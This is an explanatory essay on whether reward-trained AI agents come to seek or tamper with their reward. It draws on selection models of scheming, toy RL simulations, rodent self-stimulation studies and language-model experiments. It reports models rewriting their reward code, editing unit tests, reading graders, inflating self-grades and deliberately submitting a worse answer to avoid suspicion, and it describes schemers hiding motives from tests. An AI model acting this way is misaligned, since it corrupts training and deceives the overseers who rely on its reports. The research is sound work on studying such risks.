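Cohen's video game example depends on the agent seeing its reward as it plays. A language model in training often doesn't see its reward, because the grader scores the response after the model has finished it. The model may see something closely related, such as test results, and learn to pursue that. The example therefore doesn't show that the agent must care about the number used in the update, though an agent that wants to see passing tests might still fake them.

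Cohen then argues that if an agent has learned to pursue reward in new settings, it would at least consider doing so elsewhere and would find that it works there too. This half of his argument is weaker, because an agent can have an ability but use it only in some settings.

### A learner inside the learner

Turner restricted his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of building a model of the world and planning with it. The writer Gwern Branwen objects that the claim fails even for these methods. A simple training algorithm can produce a network that contains a more sophisticated learner, and this inner learner may optimize reward even though the training algorithm does no planning.

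In Gwern's example, a network chooses between two levers. The left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A small network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to choose left every time. If someone stops the training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps choosing left. It has learned an action that used to be rewarded, much as Turner would expect. A recurrent network, which has a memory, behaves differently if it receives the history of its own rewards and trains on a version where the rewards sometimes swap. After a swap, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its parameters are frozen.

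Researchers have built small systems like this for years. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained networks with one reinforcement learning algorithm and found that the networks' internal activity implemented a second, separate one. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the inner algorithm can have very different properties from the outer one. In theory, the inner learner approximates the best possible policy, but *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) notes that this requires the network to be expressive enough and training to find the global optimum. Nobody can guarantee that training a large language model will find that optimum.

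The lever example shows that policy-gradient training can produce a reward optimizer, but it is weaker evidence about what such training usually produces. The recurrent network tracks reward because somebody included reward in its input. Gwern also notes that once the inner learner has solved the problem, a simple rule could replace it, such as repeating the last choice unless recent choices have stopped producing reward. The rule would behave almost identically, and it would make little sense to say that it wants reward.

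### Which motives does training select?

To estimate a probability from these arguments, we need a way to compare the motives that training might produce. Alex Mallen proposed one in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). In this model, an AI's decisions result from many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what it does. Training increases the influence of some patterns and reduces that of others. Mallen defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about a particular result.

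The model has two parts. Training favours a motivation to the extent that the actions it leads to cause it to gain influence over the AI that the company finally deploys. The motivation's chances also depend on a prior, a catch-all for everything else that makes it more or less likely to arise. Mallen compares this to Bayesian updating, so we can write it roughly as

chance of a motivation after training ∝ prior × strength of selection

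Mallen gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that judges the output. The agent's actions affect the test results and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns gain influence, and an AI with influence in deployment can affect the long-run future. To judge a motivation, you find its target on this causal chain and ask whether pursuing that target would also cause the motivation to be selected.

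Whether training encourages wireheading depends largely on whether the training algorithm uses the number that the agent wants to raise. Suppose an agent wants a high number in a log that only records its reward. If it edits the log, the training algorithm still uses the true reward, so the edit doesn't strengthen the agent's motivation. If it can't edit the log, it has to write good programs to raise the number, and training strengthens the motivation. In the date-sorting example, however, the training algorithm reads the file that the agent could overwrite. Overwriting it would raise the reward used in the update, so training would strengthen whatever led the agent to do it.

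### Three families that fit equally well

Mallen finds three families of motivation that training on this simplified chain would select as strongly as possible.

Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that closely causes selection. They include reward-seekers and influence-seekers, which want influence in deployment. If developers credibly offered high reward for something harmful, a reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train away its tendency to do so. An influence-seeker would refuse in order to keep its motives hidden. Mallen considers fitness-seekers more controllable than some alternatives because they would probably keep responding to whatever developers select for.

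Schemers want something that being selected in training would help them get later. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has a reason to score well in training, because it can do more to achieve that goal if it is deployed than if it is discarded. Schemers may score slightly below the maximum, since they might sometimes risk not being selected to pursue their goal another way, or mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught.

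The remaining family is mixtures of narrower drives, which Mallen calls kludges. One drive might be to make tests pass and another to score well with the reward model, each active only in certain contexts. Together they could earn as much reward as a single-minded reward-seeker. Such a mixture does badly in a new environment where none of its drives fit, and training then tends to strengthen more general motivations. But a few drives may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

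Whenever the reward is flawed, the motives that developers intend earn less reward than any of the three. If an agent can earn more by disobeying an instruction than by following it, training pushes against obedience. A strong prior toward obedience can delay its loss but won't necessarily prevent it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that a model trained to follow written rules still learned to break them when reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so.

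### Why the prior decides so much

The three families behave alike in training, so training rewards them alike. Reward-seeking is one of several motivations that fit the training well, and which one is most likely depends on the prior. Mallen lists several considerations about the prior, but they conflict.

| Consideration | What it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Fitness-seekers and schemers | One general aim may take fewer parameters than many narrow drives |
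| Counting | Schemers | A vast number of different long-term goals would all lead to scheming |
| Speed | Narrow drives, then fitness-seekers | Narrow drives need little reasoning, and fitness-seekers needn't work out how selection serves a distant goal |
| Disuse | Reward-seekers | A schemer that only ever pursues reward in training may lose its other aims |
| Salience | Intended motives | Developers can describe the motives they want very clearly to the model |

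Mallen thinks many current models finish reinforcement learning without discovering some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to the behaviour they learned from text in pretraining. More reinforcement learning should weaken the influence of pretraining.

An invented example shows how much the prior can change the answer. Suppose someone gives prior weights of 5% to fitness-seekers, 5% to schemers, 60% to mixtures of narrow drives and 30% to intended motives, and thinks that training selects intended motives half as strongly as the rest. After training, the chance of a fitness-seeker is 5/85, or about 6%. Someone else agrees about the training but moves 25 points from narrow drives to fitness-seekers, and gets 30/85, or about 35%. Watching the whole training run together might not settle their disagreement.

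Real AIs may also have several motivations at once, so these figures might better describe how much each motivation influences a single AI than the chances of four separate kinds of AI. A fitness-seeker also isn't necessarily a reward-seeker.

### What the selection model leaves out

The basic model assumes that a company trains an AI and then deploys it, but in practice companies test the AI and change its training if they dislike something about it. Mallen points out that this makes strict reward-seekers less likely to be deployed, because developers can offer them reward for bad behaviour and see whether they take it. Schemers and influence-seekers are more likely to pass, since both want to reach deployment. Testing could therefore lower the chance of deploying a reward-seeker while raising the chance of deploying an AI that hides what it wants.

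The order of events in training may also matter. If an AI is penalized a few times early on for trying a trick, it may never try a subtler version that would have worked. The causal chain treats every round of training as alike, so it can't represent this. It also assumes that an AI understands the consequences of its actions fairly well, and some motives depend on that understanding more than others. For example, being unable to tell a test from real use would hinder a schemer more than an agent with a habit of making tests pass.

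Mallen has since said that the model's most important omission is reflection. An AI that thinks at length about what it wants, or shares memories and ideas with other copies of itself, may change its motives in ways that selection during training doesn't explain. Mallen thinks reflection might even be the main influence on what AIs end up wanting. In that case, the model would be more useful for the next few generations of AI than for the very advanced systems that worry people most.

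### Where thoughts about reward could come from

The selection model starts with a set of possible motives but doesn't explain how reward-seeking comes to be among them. A hypothesis from March 2026 offers an explanation based on "demand characteristics", a term from psychology for cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose. People may then behave as they think the experimenter wants.

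According to the hypothesis, something similar happens to language models. A model is trained on text about reward models, safety tests and grading schemes before its reinforcement learning begins. It then recognizes when a task looks like a test and reasons about what the grader is checking. This reasoning raises its score wherever the grading is imperfect, for example when a grader rewards confident answers over correct ones. Training then strengthens the reasoning, as it would anything else that raised the score.

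The model doesn't need to already want reward at any step, so the hypothesis is compatible with most of what Turner said. It also fits the increase in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured during the training of o3. One test would be to convince the model that nobody is grading it. If the hypothesis is right, its reasoning about graders should fade, whereas a schemer might keep pursuing its goal. The hypothesis leaves open whether the reasoning would eventually become a habit that no longer needs a cue.

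### When reward-seeking would win

Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has tried to work out when training would favour this kind of reasoning. In *Physics of RL* (2026), he sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, S is their average reward and L is the average reward of the others, then

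expected reward = pS + (1 − p)L

L measures what Meinke calls local skill, the habits that work on one task without the agent considering reward. Training pushes p up when S is greater than L, with a force proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L). Suppose S is 0.8 and L is 0.4. The force is about 0.0004 when p is 0.001, and 0.1 when p is 0.5, which is 250 times as strong. So reward-seeking that starts rare grows very slowly at first. Meanwhile, the agent gets better at the task by ordinary means, and if L catches up with S, training stops pushing p up.

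Each new kind of training task adds to the push towards reward-seeking if reward-seeking carries over between tasks and task-specific skills don't. For example, reasoning about what the grader wants may help with coding, essays and customer service, whereas a trick for sorting dates helps only with sorting dates. Meinke found that a model with a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, p, needs more varied training before reward-seeking takes over, with each tenfold drop in p multiplying the required number of environments by roughly the same factor.

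The pattern also appeared in simulations with varied tasks, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as local skill. The result depends heavily on these conditions. General skills such as arithmetic also carry over, which would reduce the advantage of thinking about the grader. Meinke calls several of his assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help an agent that is also thinking about reward. He thinks it would be hopeless to check the assumptions one by one in existing large training runs, and proposes building small language models in which researchers can set the quantities themselves.

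So the law doesn't yet give a probability for any real AI, but it is a reason to expect reward-seeking to become more common as developers train on more varied tasks. It also shows what they would have to measure to estimate that probability.

### The advantage of starting first

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (Geodesic Research, 2026) uses an even simpler model to study how much an agent's starting point matters. In this model, training pushes the agent towards each strategy in proportion to the chance that the agent tries it, multiplied by how far that strategy's reward exceeds the current average.

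Suppose an agent can attempt a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. At first it tries honestly 10% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and otherwise fails, so its average reward is 0.09. The push towards each behaviour is how often the agent does it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds that average. This comes to 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071 for honest work and 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.0091 for cheating, so honest work gets nearly eight times the push despite earning less. With enough further training, though, cheating takes over in this model, because once the agent usually works honestly, only cheating earns more than the average.

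When two strategies earn exactly the same reward, more training increases the lead of whichever was more likely at the start. Geodesic applied this to two motives, one aligned and one misaligned, that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. The training curves were the same whichever motive came to dominate. Real training also works from limited samples, and in Geodesic's simulations a few chance draws early on could lead identical starting models to different outcomes. A developer who trained one safe model this way couldn't assume that a second run would also produce a safe one.

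### From wanting reward to wireheading

Even a reliable estimate of how likely an AI is to seek reward would leave the likelihood of wireheading unknown. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, Meinke explained that his reward-seekers might be reasoning about what the grader wants, what will update their parameters, or what number is stored at a particular place in memory. His model treats all of these alike. But an agent that cares about the stored number has a direct reason to overwrite it, while one that reasons about what the grader wants may only ever try to please the grader.

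Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that an agent could also come to wirehead without foresight. It might tamper slightly at random, get a higher reward, tamper more, and eventually do so reliably. The policy-gradient formula allows this because it reinforces an accidental edit to the score file as much as a good program with the same score. For an AI that might hit its reward button while exploring, Turner had advised keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. For the coding agent, that means denying it write access to the score file from the first round of training, regardless of what anyone believes about its motives.

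## What do human and animal reward systems suggest?

People and animals with direct control over a reward signal often use it compulsively, but many turn it down when they have a good alternative. The share that preferred the artificial signal ranges from under 10% to 100% across the experiments, depending largely on how strong the signal was and what else the animals could choose.

A brain, like a training algorithm, uses an internal signal to adjust future behaviour. An animal normally can't change this signal directly, just as the coding agent can't change its score if developers keep it out of the score file. Experimenters have been giving animals a way to do this since the 1950s, and addictive drugs give people something close to it.

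### Rats that could stimulate their own brains

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in 1953. In an account that HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints, Olds recalled that they had planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. They noticed a rat returning to the place where it had received a pulse of current, then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that four rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, spent 75–92% of their time responding when the current was on and 6–21% when it was off.

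*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported that the effect could be much stronger elsewhere in the brain. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. With electrodes in the most effective places, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

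Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for food. When later experimenters offered rats both food and stimulation for a limited time each day, the rats gave up food for stimulation to the point of starvation.

But whether rats stimulated themselves depended on where the electrode was. Olds describes an early test of 76 electrodes, placed to sample the midbrain and forebrain roughly at random. At 36 of these points the rats stimulated themselves repeatedly, at 11 they avoided the current, and at the other 29 it made no difference. Rats also lost interest in some of the rewarding points. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in a 24-hour session.

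Animals that stimulate their own reward systems seem to do so for the stimulation rather than out of habit. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever to activate neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning. When the experimenters switched the stimulation off, the mice slowed down immediately, whereas mice pressing for food give up more gradually. The experimenters then reversed the rule, so that stimulation came automatically every 10 seconds unless the mouse pressed, and all the mice quickly learned to press less. *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* found a similar drop in responding for stimulation of another part of the reward system, from an average of 460 touches in a session to 48 on the day the laser was off.

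Like Gwern's recurrent network, these mice were following the signal itself, but they had a lever only because someone had built one and connected it to their brains.

### People with electrodes

Very few people have had a similar device, and doctors chose them because they were ill, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common the behavior is. They do show that understanding what is happening doesn't always protect a person.

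In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old man known as B-19, in an experiment meant to "cure" his homosexuality. B-19 had a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse, and was in police custody when he agreed to take part, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. For limited periods he could use a push-button device to stimulate different parts of his brain. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested whenever the experimenters took the device away.

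Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain. The stimulation produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints part of the case report. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back.

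Hibbard said that foresight kept him off methamphetamine. This woman apparently could foresee the harm too, and her requests for limits show that she still cared about it. Foresight may protect an agent much less after its first contact with an artificial reward than before. Portenoy and colleagues concluded from the case that addiction to deep brain stimulation is possible, but the case doesn't show how common it is.

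### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, doubts that the electrodes in these cases produced intense pleasure. He distinguishes wanting, the motivation to work for something, from liking, the pleasure of getting it.

Berridge judges liking in rats by their facial reactions, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food, but they still react to sugar as though they like it. Brain stimulation that makes rats eat more doesn't make them react as though the food tastes better. A rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation thousands of times an hour may therefore want the stimulation intensely while getting little pleasure from it.

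The human evidence is mixed. Patient B-19 reported pleasure from self-stimulation, but Heath had concluded from two earlier patients that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure (*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*).

If Berridge is right, an AI wouldn't need to feel anything to wirehead. Reinforcement can make an action more likely without making it pleasant, and the policy-gradient formula has no term for pleasure. Reward may not depend on pleasure even in rats, yet people who dismiss wireheading because machines have no feelings assume that it does.

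### When something else is available

Olds's rats had little to do except press the pedal. Many later addiction studies similarly let animals choose only between taking a drug and not taking it. The review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* reports that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have more options.

The best-known example is *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007). Rats chose eight times a day between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and a lever that gave them 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day they tried each lever twice before choosing, so they knew what each one did. The sweet water was preferred by 94% of the rats.

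Lenoir and colleagues tried several ways of reversing this preference. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions. They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds and required more presses for both rewards. They also tested 11 rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, more than tripling their intake. In every case, most rats still chose sweet water, and none of the 11 heavy users preferred cocaine.

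Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, combined five years of experiments in which rats chose between cocaine and sweet water. They found that 16 of 184 rats (8.7%) preferred cocaine. Even among the heaviest past users, fewer than 15% did. To measure the strength of the preference for sweet water, the researchers increased the number of lever presses it required. The rats became indifferent when sweet water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine.

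The same study shows that an experiment with one lever can be misleading. When only one reward was available at a time, 29 rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water, but only five of them preferred cocaine when they could choose. They worked harder for cocaine partly because it is a stimulant, so each dose made them press more vigorously for the next. Adding a ten-minute wait after each reward removed the difference in effort.

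Company can have a similar effect. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a paper on addiction treatment, describes a 2021 study by Venniro and colleagues in which rats chose between cocaine and access to another rat. Every rat chose company every time, unless the experimenters delayed it considerably or attached a punishment to it. But in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats chose alcohol almost exclusively, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger.

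Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, so it's also less clear that these rats were resisting artificial reward. By the test used earlier, drinking it is closer to specification gaming than to wireheading, because the rat leaves its taste receptors alone and finds something that strongly activates them. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that these receptors evolved where sugar was scarce, so very sweet water produces an unnaturally large reward signal. However, the rats also preferred ordinary sugar water to cocaine, so their choice didn't depend on the sweetener lacking calories.

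### Stronger signals and punishment

Cocaine affects the brain in many ways, so it is an imperfect model of an agent that writes directly to its own reward. Optogenetics, in which researchers alter neurons to respond to light and then activate them through an optical fibre, is a closer match. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026), 68 mice that weren't short of food chose between a drop of fat solution and a brief activation of their own dopamine neurons. About 40% preferred the fat, 41% had no clear preference and 19% preferred the stimulation.

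A stronger signal changed this result. All 27 mice in a separate group, which had trained with stimulation 15 times as long, preferred it to the fat. When the stimulation carried a risk of a mild electric shock to the feet, 18 of them switched to fat and nine kept choosing stimulation.

The researchers found a similar effect with cocaine. At a high dose, 27 of 49 mice preferred it to fat, but at a lower dose none of 25 did. In the saccharin experiments, by contrast, rats still preferred sweet water at much larger doses. The species, the alternative reward and the time between doses all differed, and nobody has shown which of these explains the discrepancy.

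Pascoli and colleagues also ran a test without an alternative, in which 124 mice worked for the longer stimulation and then received a shock with every third stimulation. Despite the shocks, 52 mice (42%) kept going, while 72 largely stopped. In a similar test with cocaine, reported in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, eight of 35 mice (23%) persisted. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a different laboratory, found the same split and traced part of it to a midbrain region that responded less to the shocks in the persistent mice. Some of the persistent mice may therefore be reacting less to the punishment rather than wanting the stimulation more.

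These experiments also tested a theory about why artificial rewards become so powerful. Dopamine release behaves much like R − b in the REINFORCE formula, the reward minus what the learner expected. Once a mouse has learned to expect the fat, eating it no longer causes a burst of dopamine, but direct stimulation still does, no matter how familiar it is. If that burst always signals that things went better than expected, each use should increase the stimulation's value, without any obvious limit.

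Pascoli and colleagues gave 29 of the mice at least 500 more trials with the brief stimulation over about a month. The mice's dopamine response to the signal announcing the stimulation didn't grow, and their preferences didn't shift towards the stimulation. A policy-gradient algorithm in the same position would keep making the rewarded action more likely as long as the reward R exceeded the baseline b. Something in the brain evidently limits this reinforcement, and AI training may not include an equivalent.

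### What human values are supposed to show

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, draw a more optimistic lesson from people. Human brains learn from reward, yet most people don't spend their lives pursuing dopamine. They care about friends, children, work and much else. Turner and Pope infer that training an AI with reward needn't make it want reward for its own sake.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen replies that this argument works only if people get all their goals from reinforcement learning, which he thinks is plainly false. He points out that people feel attracted to others before they have had any romantic contact, so past rewards can't have taught them to want it. He gives the fear of snakes as another example. If evolution built many of our goals directly into the brain, it is unsurprising that we don't give them up for dopamine,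 and our behaviour is weak evidence about an agent whose goals all come from reward.

Turner and Pope had argued that it would be very hard for evolution to attach a feeling to a learned concept, such as fear to the concept of death, because the concept forms somewhere in the brain during a person's life and genes have no obvious way of locating it. Cohen accepts that this seems hard but says that evolution has clearly done it for attraction, whatever the mechanism. He suspects that other instincts specifically block easy ways of getting reward. For example, people who are full could chew food for the taste and spit it out, but most find the idea disgusting and pointless.

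Cohen is right that people aren't blank reward learners, but his examples don't show how much of human motivation is innate. An innate reward doesn't imply an innate goal. If the brain rewards a teenager for merely looking at certain people, the teenager could learn to seek them out before any physical contact. People also learn, at least in part, to care deeply about things evolution can't have specified, such as chess or a particular football club, and they give up easier pleasures for them.

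Language models don't start reinforcement learning as blank reward learners either, because they have already learned from human text. That pretraining might give them goals that compete with reward, as instincts do in people, but it might also give them the idea of pursuing reward, as Turner now thinks. So the human case is at best weak evidence for or against wireheading in language models until somebody shows whether pretraining works like an instinct.

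### Evolution, access and the experience machine

Tomasik gives two further reasons why wireheading is rare in nature. First, animals that find a drug more rewarding than food or mating leave fewer descendants, so if the drug is common enough, selection will make later generations find it less rewarding. Second, boredom helps prevent wireheading, since a learner that never tires of one source of reward may keep using it until it dies of exhaustion or thirst.

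The other reason is that animals can't reach their own reward circuits, and most don't understand that they have any. People also can't rewrite their beliefs at will, because no nerve connections run from the brain's control centres to the places that store beliefs. Someone running from a predator, for example, can't decide to believe that they are relaxing on a beach.

The choice experiments support the point about access better than the point about selection. Wild rats had no electrodes and presumably very little cocaine, so they had no opportunity to evolve resistance to either. Yet over 90% of laboratory rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. Their strong preference for sweetness seems to have protected them, and an AI would need a similarly strong competing preference to be protected in the same way.

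People may refuse artificial rewards because they value things other than their own experience. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated this in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. In Tomasik's version, the machine would convince you that you, your family and the whole world were perfectly happy. He thinks people would refuse because they know their families would have to manage without them.

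Suppose a parent gives full weight to their own happiness and half weight to that of each of their two children. Everyone is currently at 6 out of 10, so the total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. The machine would raise the parent to 10. If each child would fall to 1, the total would be 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, and the parent would refuse. If each child would fall only to 3, the total would be 10 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 13, and the parent would accept. Caring about the outside world therefore makes wireheading less attractive without ruling it out, and the decision depends on the weights.

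### How the choice of cases changes the estimate

A base rate for AI could come from any of these groups, and the table shows how much the resulting rates differ.

| Cases counted | What counts as wireheading | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mice offered fat or long stimulation | Preferring stimulation | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Electrode sites in rats with a pedal | Repeated self-stimulation | 47% (36 of 76) |
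| Mice with long stimulation and no alternative | Continuing despite shocks | 42% (52 of 124) |
| Mice offered fat or long stimulation with a risk of shock | Preferring stimulation | 33% (9 of 27) |
| People who use addictive drugs | Becoming addicted | About 20–30% |
| Mice offered fat or brief stimulation | Preferring stimulation | 19% |
| Rats offered sweet water or cocaine | Preferring cocaine | 8.7% (16 of 184) |
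| All people | Compulsively stimulating their own brain with an electrode | Almost 0% |

The bottom row is close to zero because hardly anyone has an electrode, whereas the other rows cover only individuals who already have access. Someone who thinks a future agent has a 20% chance of being able to reach its reward would put the chance of wireheading at about 2% using the rate for rats offered cocaine, and at 20% using the rate for mice offered long stimulation.

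The rows also measure different events. Everyone who takes an addictive drug has interfered with their reward system at least once, so the rate of single acts among drug users is 100%. Addiction is closer to a stable preference, and only about a quarter of users become addicted.

The coding agent can always try to earn its reward honestly, so experiments that offered a real alternative to the lever are more relevant than those that offered only the lever. The most important comparison is between the artificial reward and the honest one. Falsifying the score raises the reward only from 0.95 to 1 for an agent that can pass 19 of its 20 tests, but from 0.2 to 1 for an agent that can pass only four. The animal evidence suggests that the second agent is more likely to tamper, but doesn't show how much more likely.

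### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Several differences suggest that AI systems with access might wirehead more than animals do:

- An agent that works with files may reach its reward using the same skills it uses for its job, while an animal needs a surgeon or a drug.
- A capable model can read about how its training works and plan to interfere with it. Mice and rats have to discover the lever by trial and error.
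- Software doesn't need sleep or food, and a training algorithm has no boredom unless somebody adds it.
- Evolution has had a very long time to remove animals that pursued harmful rewards. Developers have had only a few generations of models.

Other differences point the opposite way:

- Experimenters deliberately gave the animals a lever and let them practise with it, often for hundreds of trials. Developers try to prevent their models from practising.
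- The animals received the signal as they acted and kept learning from it. A language model often doesn't see its reward, and may have none after deployment.
- Developers can inspect an agent's actions and penalize tampering far more heavily than a mild shock, although this works only for tampering that they detect.

Most of these points concern access, which developers partly control. None of them is quantified, so we can't use them to work out how far to move from 8.7% or 42%.

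Chance differences between similar brains may decide which animals become compulsive. In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, Pascoli and colleagues (2018) studied mice of nearly identical genetic stock in the same apparatus. Some kept pressing and others stopped, and the persistent mice had a stronger connection between two brain regions. Strengthening that connection made mice that had stopped press compulsively, and weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect. Similarly, chance draws led identical models to different outcomes in Geodesic's simulations.

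Some mice in a group become compulsive and others don't. But a company usually trains one model and runs many copies of it, which share the same parameters and so most of the same tendencies. If the 42% figure carried over to AI, it would be better read as a 42% chance that nearly all the copies become compulsive than as a forecast that 42% of them will.

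## What have experiments on language models found?

In experiments, language models have tampered with their own reward, and some change their behaviour sharply when they come to believe their grader wants something different. These results are strong evidence that single acts of wireheading happen, but much weaker evidence that any model has a stable preference for reward or gets one from ordinary training. None of the experiments tests whether a model would seize power to protect its reward.

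### Models that rewrote their own reward

In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, each allowing bolder cheating than the last. The first tasks rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's politics or flattering the user's work, and a later one let it alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then tested the model on a new task in which it could reach what looked like the code for its own reward.

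The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials it also altered the tests that could have exposed the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true rate was very probably below 0.003%. The series of tasks therefore raised the rate more than fortyfold. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

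This is wireheading in the full sense. It establishes the first of the four events for this model, because a one-in-730 chance per run makes at least one act nearly certain over enough runs. But a model that tampers this rarely has no stable preference for tampering, and its training was artificial.

Later models have learned to tamper from simpler training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, regardless of how the model got it to pass. According to Højmark and colleagues, both models learned to edit the test files. Redwood was trying to produce models that cheat, so this result doesn't show how often a company's normal training would produce one.

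Reports on commercial models more often describe an agent that reads its grader. In some tests, checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved partway through training) opened the grading script or searched for it in up to a third of samples. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

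An agent that only reads its grader does not change the reward process, so these are cases of specification gaming rather than wireheading. They still matter for estimating the likelihood of wireheading, because an agent that has found the scoring script needs only write access to change it.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model's reward is a mark that it gives itself. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and to summarize news articles in one sentence. They ran each task in three versions:

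- Control. An outside score sets the reward, and the model doesn't grade itself.
- Honest. The model also gives its answer a grade between 0 and 1, but the reward ignores the grade.
- Selfgrade. The model's own grade is the reward.

The last two versions use the same prompts, so a difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version climbed to about 0.95, while the outside score stayed at about 0.05. In the Control version, the outside score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation appeared without any incentive.

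Some of that 0.55 may come from the outside score, ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that fairly graded it 0.7 would look badly overconfident. The other two tasks avoid this problem because their answers are plainly right or wrong. On those tasks, inflation was zero or below when grades didn't count, but it appeared when they did, reaching about 0.20 for film reviews. This effect is much smaller than 0.55 but easier to trust.

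Inflating grades didn't always replace the task. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while awarding itself higher marks than it had earned.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and it fits the broad definition, since the model falsifies the measurement that produces its reward. But the experimenters had the model grade itself. Under that setup, the REINFORCE formula predicts inflation in any model that sometimes gives itself a high mark, regardless of its goals. The experiment shows that single acts of wireheading become routine when a model has complete access to the measurement and tampering carries no penalty, but not that either model would seek such access. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might refrain from tampering or do it more subtly.

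### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied models' motives rather than tampering. They made models believe that the grader and the developer disagreed, in order to distinguish reward-seeking models from well-behaved ones.

They could have described the disagreement in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the description or take it for a test. GPT-5.5 did the latter and wrote code in the style the users wanted. The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model further on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as true, until the model acts as though it were a fact. Their contrastive version works as follows:

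1. Choose a feature of code with no right answer, such as whether a program puts text in single or double quotation marks.
2. Choose a rival to the grader. The rivals were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that the model should care little about, a fictional EU law.
3. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards single quotes, and a matching set in which the rival wants double quotes.
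4. Train one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one uses single quotes.

The documents describe what the grader and the rival want but never how AI systems respond, so the model has no example to imitate.

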